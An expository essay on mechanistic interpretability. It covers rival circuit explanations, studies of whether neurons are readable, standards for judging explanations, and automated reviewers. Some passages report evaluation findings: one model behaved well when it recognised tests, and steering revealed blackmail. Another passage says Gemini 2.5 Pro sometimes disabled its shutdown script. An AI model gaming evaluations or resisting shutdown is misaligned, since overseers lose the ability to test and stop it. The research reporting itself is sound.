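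### The argument against "the mechanism"

The case against calling a circuit or algorithm "the mechanism" has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A researcher who calls an explanation "the mechanism" because it passed certain tests implies that no incompatible explanation passes them.
2. Incompatible explanations do pass them.
3. Passing those tests therefore doesn't justify the word "the".

The conclusion is only about the evidence, so the network may still have a single mechanism, and the researcher may have found it. Someone could reject the first premise by saying that "the circuit" is only a convenient name, but then they shouldn't treat everything outside the circuit as irrelevant.

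Méloux and colleagues tested the second premise on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then interpreted the neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

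Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms, and both fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways altogether.

None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

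These counts may overstate the problem in practice. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A circuit also counted as valid if it could do the task alone, even if the rest of the network could do the task without it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop after four gates. Still, the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits.

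Chen and colleagues found two competing explanations of how a pretrained model, GPT-2, does the indirect-object task. They searched for a circuit that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both produced the right name every time. Removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so both also passed a test of completeness.

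But the edges they share probably matter a lot. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them produced it 87% of the time.

Chen and colleagues deny that these three edges are an essential core, because they found good circuits without them when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. On the full task, however, circuits found without the three edges were right only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The second premise holds for lists of edges, since very different lists pass the same tests, but it is less clear that GPT-2 has several separate mechanisms for the task.

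### One model, 15,840 analyses

Chen and colleagues were looking for rival explanations, but explanations can also diverge when researchers merely make different reasonable choices. In August 2026, Mahale published 15,840 preregistered analyses of the same task in GPT-2 small. The resulting statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median pair of circuits behind them shared 4% of their edges.

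Mahale was interested in the EU AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would contradict it. The original plan was to run 18,480 combinations of search method, ablation type, altered prompts, performance measure, threshold for choosing the circuit's size, prompt wording and random seed, but one of the seven search methods crashed.

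The figure of 73.2% is what Mahale calls the flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of combinations that yielded a statement (7,561 in this study), and $n_c$ is the number that yielded statement $c$. Suppose six of ten analyses yield "early layers" and four yield "late layers". Then $F = 1 - \left(\frac{6}{10} \cdot \frac{5}{9} + \frac{4}{10} \cdot \frac{3}{9}\right) \approx 0.53$. Mahale's analyses produced nine different statements, so the flip rate could be at most about 0.89, which would require all nine to be equally common.

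Agreeing on any one setting would not solve the problem. Fixing the performance measure had the largest effect, reducing the flip rate to 59%. Fixing any other setting left the rate above 70%, and fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Across all sizes, random circuits seemed more consistent than discovered ones, with a lower flip rate of 67.7%, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 of the model's components, and every such circuit therefore leads to the same statement.

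Even the comparison at equal size needs care, because it averages over circuit sizes with very different results. All 2,692 discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, while circuits with 100 edges had a flip rate of 58%. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits still disagreed more often than random ones.

The study is also weaker evidence for the second premise than the headline figure suggests. Each circuit had met the threshold for its own performance measure, but the smallest ones picked the right name only about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so they are not serious rivals to circuits that work. More than half of the combinations yielded no circuit, and one of the four measures accounted for just over half of those that did. The results also come from one small model on one task. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a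 model from a different family, but had not yet run it.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and must continue with D. The researchers made versions of the task with words of different frequencies, from rare to very common, and one version that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each version in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

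The circuits for copying rare and common words differed, but in Pythia-1.4B most of the variation came from the search used to find them. Circuits for different word frequencies had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, while two circuits for the same frequency had an index of only 0.39. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers then tested whether edges found for only one word frequency helped specifically with words of that frequency. They started with the edges shared by the circuits for every version of the task and added the edges unique to one version. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which ACDC had found those edges and by 73 points on the others, so the supposedly specialised edges were useful for all words. When the researchers also swapped activations between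 runs with rare and common words in the four larger models, the output followed the source run at least 94% of the time.

These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

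*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the differences between circuits partly to unstable searches and partly to the existence of many small subgraphs that do the same job. Its results would also fit a model with several independent routes for copying, but they don't establish that such routes exist. Nearly all the heads that perform the induction procedure were in the part that the circuits shared. The claim that these models copy with induction heads could therefore be right even if it is wrong to call any one list of edges the circuit for copying. The evidence comes from one model family, and the only support from a second task is a smaller set of tests on subject-verb agreement.

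This might also explain Mahale's result, if the settings merely pick out different versions of one mechanism. Mahale argues that they do not, because the circuits fail on different examples. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but some agreement is inevitable. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

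$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, so the explanation from the copying task doesn't account for the disagreement Mahale found. It doesn't show that the circuits contain different mechanisms. Kappa would be near zero for any two circuits that guess, as many of the smallest ones seem to. Guessing can't explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. However, circuits with a shared core could make different errors if different connections around it were cut. Mahale compared only which answers were right and did not test whether edges or activations could be swapped between circuits.

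### Groups of neurons

Researchers sometimes present a small group of neurons as the cause of an answer. In a 2026 demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After the researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The demonstration shows that the chosen group affects the answer, but not whether removing a smaller or entirely different group would have the same effect.

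*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied this in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. The model then preferred the first-step answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

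A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first-step answer. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and describes the finding as exploratory.

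Arithmetic alone could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the group looks unique only in the second. The effects Yavuz measured were close to additive, so arithmetic is probably part of the explanation. The test also covered only the 12 selected neurons, and other neurons might form alternative sets even when the model is confident.

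### Three ways to respond

One response, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, is to claim only an equivalence class, the set of explanations that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for properties of a network's representations: the evidence identifies a property exactly when every member of the class has it. For the copying task, this would allow a claim about induction heads but not about a particular list of edges. This approach also suits steering, where vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect.

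This is the most honest way to report current results, but nobody can list every circuit in a large language model that passes a given test, so researchers see only those their searches happen to find. The part that all these circuits share can shrink as researchers find more. In Chen and colleagues' searches, it fell from 96 edges to 11. The class of passing explanations may also be too broad to be informative. For example, it can include every algorithm that solves the task if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex.

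Another response is to add stricter tests, which can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. There is some evidence that stricter tests work for circuits. Chen and colleagues used a second search method to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, and the lowest Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.06. When the circuits instead had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34.

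Stricter tests also rule out explanations that pass only lenient ones. Many studies keep every connection from a selected component, even those the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Yavuz found another example in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

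Stricter tests may still leave more than one explanation. Researchers often break ties by choosing the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In their experiments, preferring simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. This addresses stability but not uniqueness, because a method can choose the same circuit every time even when others are equally good.

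The last response is to accept several explanations and choose between them according to purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not care which of two successful explanations is closer to the truth.

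This is reasonable when the explanations lead to the same decisions, but often they don't. An auditor who wants to monitor a behaviour has to know whether to look in the early layers or the late ones. In Mahale's study, the two most common statements disagreed about this. Mahale proposes that developers file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. The most common statement about GPT-2 had 41% support.

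## What counts as a successful explanation, and how disputes are settled

Mahale's threshold measures agreement between analyses, but analyses can agree on an explanation that is too vague to be useful. Nearly every analysis of GPT-2 would support the statement "attention heads are involved", for example. Researchers also need a standard of success, and they don't share one. Some want a complete causal account of the network. Others ask whether an explanation is useful, whether it predicts new cases, or whether it is simple and ties many observations together. The same research can succeed by one standard and fail by another, and people who argue about it often don't notice that they are using different standards.

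### A complete causal account

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the most demanding standard, a full understanding of how neural networks work. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. A programmer who instead adds print statements to faulty code learns a little from each run and may piece together a misleading picture. Full understanding matters most for questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). Gao adds that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

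Nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but Gao suggests two ways to measure progress towards it. To test features, researchers would write an explanation of when each one is active, use the explanation to simulate its activations, and substitute these for the real ones. To test circuits, they would use causal scrubbing or a successor to it. The model should perform as well as before in both cases. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests. This creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

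As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, with circuits in new models that Gao's group trained to have sparse circuits. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity. These circuits also passed a slightly harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than over sentences from the task. But the group built these models to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. Even in the new models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

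One commenter on the essay objects that full understanding is impossible because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if the person only had to answer any single question, given plenty of time, a complete answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might overturn it. If researchers instead accept good arguments that fall short of proof, self-repair complicates those arguments, and it is no longer clear what makes the project ambitious. This is a strong objection to treating full understanding as the endpoint, but a weaker one to Gao's measures, which can show that one partial explanation is better than another without defining a complete one.

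### Usefulness on a concrete task

Other researchers had become dissatisfied with reverse engineering. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had produced no insight into AI behaviour because the field rested on a flawed assumption. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) took a milder position, announcing that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would judge its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a problem with future ones.

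The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. Concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be largely false. Autoencoders did help them discover things they had not thought to look for, such as features that are active when a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for exploration, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

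Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team repaired a broken safety test with only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

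That success is hard to interpret because a steering vector might cause bad behaviour as a side effect instead of revealing what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested. All of these vectors would have passed if the proxy task had been to stop the model from mentioning tests.

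Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will generalise. Google DeepMind accepts part of this objection. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends testing on different data and replacing any proxy that stops tracking the real goal. But future models may differ in ways that the available data doesn't cover. To decide which differences matter, researchers need some idea of why the method works, which brings them closer to Gao's position.

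Another worry is that researchers will prioritize task performance over understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods require extra resources and still have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. Research then survives if it beats those baselines, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

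Google DeepMind does allow exploratory projects, but its researchers aim to know within two weeks whether one is working. They then look for a task that would confirm the finding. Lindsey's team also uses tasks mainly as a final check. Its project on how models represent their "assistant" character began with a month or two of trying things without a clear goal. According to Google DeepMind, the project might have produced nothing if the researchers had insisted on a task from the start.

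The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gao also wants measurable progress, and Google DeepMind counts a correct prediction about a model as success on a task. They differ mostly over whether an explanation that accounts for more of the network is progress in itself. Gao thinks it is, while Google DeepMind would wait to see what the explanation makes possible.

### Prediction and explanatory virtues

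Prediction appeals to both sides because they can check it without agreeing on what a feature or a circuit is. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told it that it would be shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. If so, a clearer prompt should help. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

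The researchers did not look inside the model. Their successful prediction supports their explanation, but a firmer instruction might also have worked on a model that understood the situation and was ignoring a weaker request.

A correct prediction is better evidence for an explanation when it is more surprising. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour in novel situations better than someone who only reads the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues applied much the same standard, and the tools they tested did not meet it. But prediction can succeed without any explanation, as it did for the models they trained to predict behaviour.

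Philosophers of science have long argued that good explanations have other virtues besides fitting the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) applied this idea to interpretability, drawing on four traditions from that field. The virtues they consider include simplicity and unification (explaining many observations with one account). Such virtues are most useful when several explanations pass the same tests. In the dispute over group operations, for instance, unification was a reason to prefer Wu and colleagues' account to the two earlier ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

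However, they acknowledge that simplicity is hard to define. XOR ("A or B, but not both") takes one step if the researcher's list of basic operations includes it, but four if the list contains only AND, OR and NOT. Changing the list can therefore change which of two algorithms is simpler, without revealing anything new about the network. There is also no obvious reason for training to produce mechanisms that people find elegant. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to choose what to test next, but simplicity is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

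### Cats, cars and dogs

These standards came into conflict in October 2026 over an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata had helped establish the view that individual neurons are mostly unreadable. The evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In another part of the network, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Researchers usually explained these findings as superposition.

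Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejects this interpretation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. The essay also argues that if the network had been storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read it back out, and Cammarata says that none does.

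The claim about the dogs is fairly easy to check, because it concerns the network's connections. The claim about the V shape needs more care, because a person who looks for a common property after the fact will usually find one. The explanation would be much more convincing if other V shapes activated the neuron and pictures of cats or cars without a V did not.

Retraining the network provided a better test. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300 and found that neurons in the smaller networks instead represented broader concepts. A small network might use one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer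 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the network's size and the amount of training data the same. The result could have gone the other way, so it is stronger evidence than either rereading, although it depends on who judges which neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea unifies many odd observations, but it is flexible, since a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two concepts. As a negative control, researchers could mix passages that activate different neurons, tell raters that all the passages activate the same neuron, and count how often the raters still find a connection.

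### Evidence from current models

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats the two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions all changed between the two studies, so the increase does not measure how much cleaner networks have become.

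Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on definitions. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on text about other sea voyages and steam engines, so it has more uses if weak activations count. An automatic tool had flagged some of the neuron's other uses as unrelated, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

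*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed the essay with a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It lists three results that would have counted against using neurons as units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role, they might have been strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might have been too vague to predict when they would be active. Because the paper states these possibilities, its claim is much easier to evaluate than a general statement that networks are clean.

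The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents then described the neurons, and a second model using those descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

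Using random text as the comparison makes the 95% easier to achieve, as it does for the interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders. A harder comparison would use passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. If a passage written to fit the description strongly activates the neuron, the description captures something the neuron responds to, but the test doesn't show what else the neuron responds to.

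Another of their tests resembles the one Gao proposed for features. They replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The test covered only the range in which neurons are strongly active. Small errors that hardly matter for one neuron could also add up if researchers replaced thousands at once.

An outside study soon tested whether neurons are as sparse in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, "dense" models, which have no separate experts:

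| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both studies can be right about sparsity. Whether sparsity makes a network easy to understand depends on whether the share of neurons one has to consider matters, or their number. A small share helps someone who is labeling one neuron at a time, because they can mostly ignore the weak activations. But explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicted a word still means considering 286,000 neurons.

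inneratom-ai also examined the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, because it processes every token. If its neurons count as well, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of neurons came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

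*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, provided separate support for neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

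This 1% and the share of neurons that Cammarata calls unclean measure different things. Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so a neuron that did unrelated jobs at different times would pass their test. Cammarata counted jobs across many passages.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher reportedly called it the most important AI paper of the year. According to *Media Monitor*, however, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it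 changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Nanda also thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called the pace of innovation incredible and said the number of success stories was rising fast.

Experiments can settle the factual parts of the disagreement. Researchers can check whether any later neuron uses the information about cars in the dog neurons, whether smaller networks mix more unrelated concepts, and whether neuron descriptions still work on unusual text. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model can learn only from the prompt. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. "Little more than a hunch" was a fair description of parts of the essay in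 October, but it fits the November studies less well.

The rest of the disagreement is about what it means to understand a network. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one main function, while Hilton's 0.01% concerns how much of a model's workings anyone can explain, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Nobody can check Hilton's figure without first defining what it measures. A network could have a correct label on every neuron while nobody knew how the neurons work together. Something similar happened on a small scale in the group-operations dispute. Cammarata accepts that the essay doesn't offer a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

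The results so far are mixed by the pragmatic standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. These results would be useful even if Hilton's figure were correct, and they don't show that it is wrong.

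### Replication and public review

Replication works best when it does more than repeat the original experiment. The study of 23 models used Goodfire's own limit on the rise in loss, so its results are directly comparable with Goodfire's. It also reported absolute numbers as well as shares, which changed the meaning of the original finding. Attempts to repeat the rhyming result from Claude were similarly informative because they used other models.

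When two research teams explain the same network differently, a third study can test both accounts. Wu and colleagues did this for networks that perform group operations, but they also had their own explanation to defend. Such a study would be fairest if each team wrote down its predictions in advance and approved how the others formalised its account.

Shared benchmarks such as MIB prevent some arguments about method because everyone runs the same test, but people can still disagree about whether the test measures the right thing. The debate over AxBench, for example, shifted from the autoencoders to the benchmark's labels.

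Lan and colleagues propose continuous public review, so that researchers keep checking a claim after publication. Ordinary peer review happens once, usually before anyone outside the original group has rerun the experiments. Anyone who read only the first version of Jacopin's study of planning, for example, would have missed the later correction.

It is hard to get people to review this work. Gao's point about incentives applies to reviewers too, because checking someone else's circuit is slow and brings little credit. Public attention is also a poor guide to what needs checking. Cammarata's essay became world news within days, but the study of 23 models, which inneratom-ai posted on the discussion site LessWrong, drew no comments there in its first days.

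### Automated reviewers

AI agents could do some of this work cheaply. MechEvalAgent, introduced in 2026, examines the code and data behind an interpretability study instead of relying on the paper's account. It checks whether the experiments fit the stated goal, whether rerunning the code reproduces the results, and whether the findings generalise. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, found substantial methodological problems, and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers had missed.

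Those extra issues are the best argument for using such a system, since a reviewer that only agreed with people would add little except speed. Rerunning code is especially useful for catching results that don't follow from the experiments, but less useful for catching a poor choice of method. All 15,840 of Mahale's analyses could reproduce perfectly, and the explanations would still contradict one another. An automated reviewer would have to try other reasonable settings to notice the contradictions, which takes far more computing than repeating the original experiment.

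Agents also do interpretability research, and they have proved difficult to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs experiments and revises its hypotheses about what the components of a circuit do. On six circuit-analysis tasks from published research, its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts.

That result was less convincing on closer examination. The experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, so an agent could lose marks for finding something they had missed. Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. The agent's language model may have been trained on the original papers. An agent that describes certain heads in GPT-2 as name movers might have discovered their role, recalled it from training, or made an informed guess from the task.

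The same paper proposes an evaluation that doesn't need an expert's answer. It tests whether components proposed to have the same function can replace one another, as they should if they are interchangeable. This avoids rewarding an agent for remembering published results, but it has the usual problems of interventions, such as other components compensating for the change. Agents could also be tested on unpublished networks with known mechanisms. An agent can't have read about these networks, and the people who built them know the right answer.
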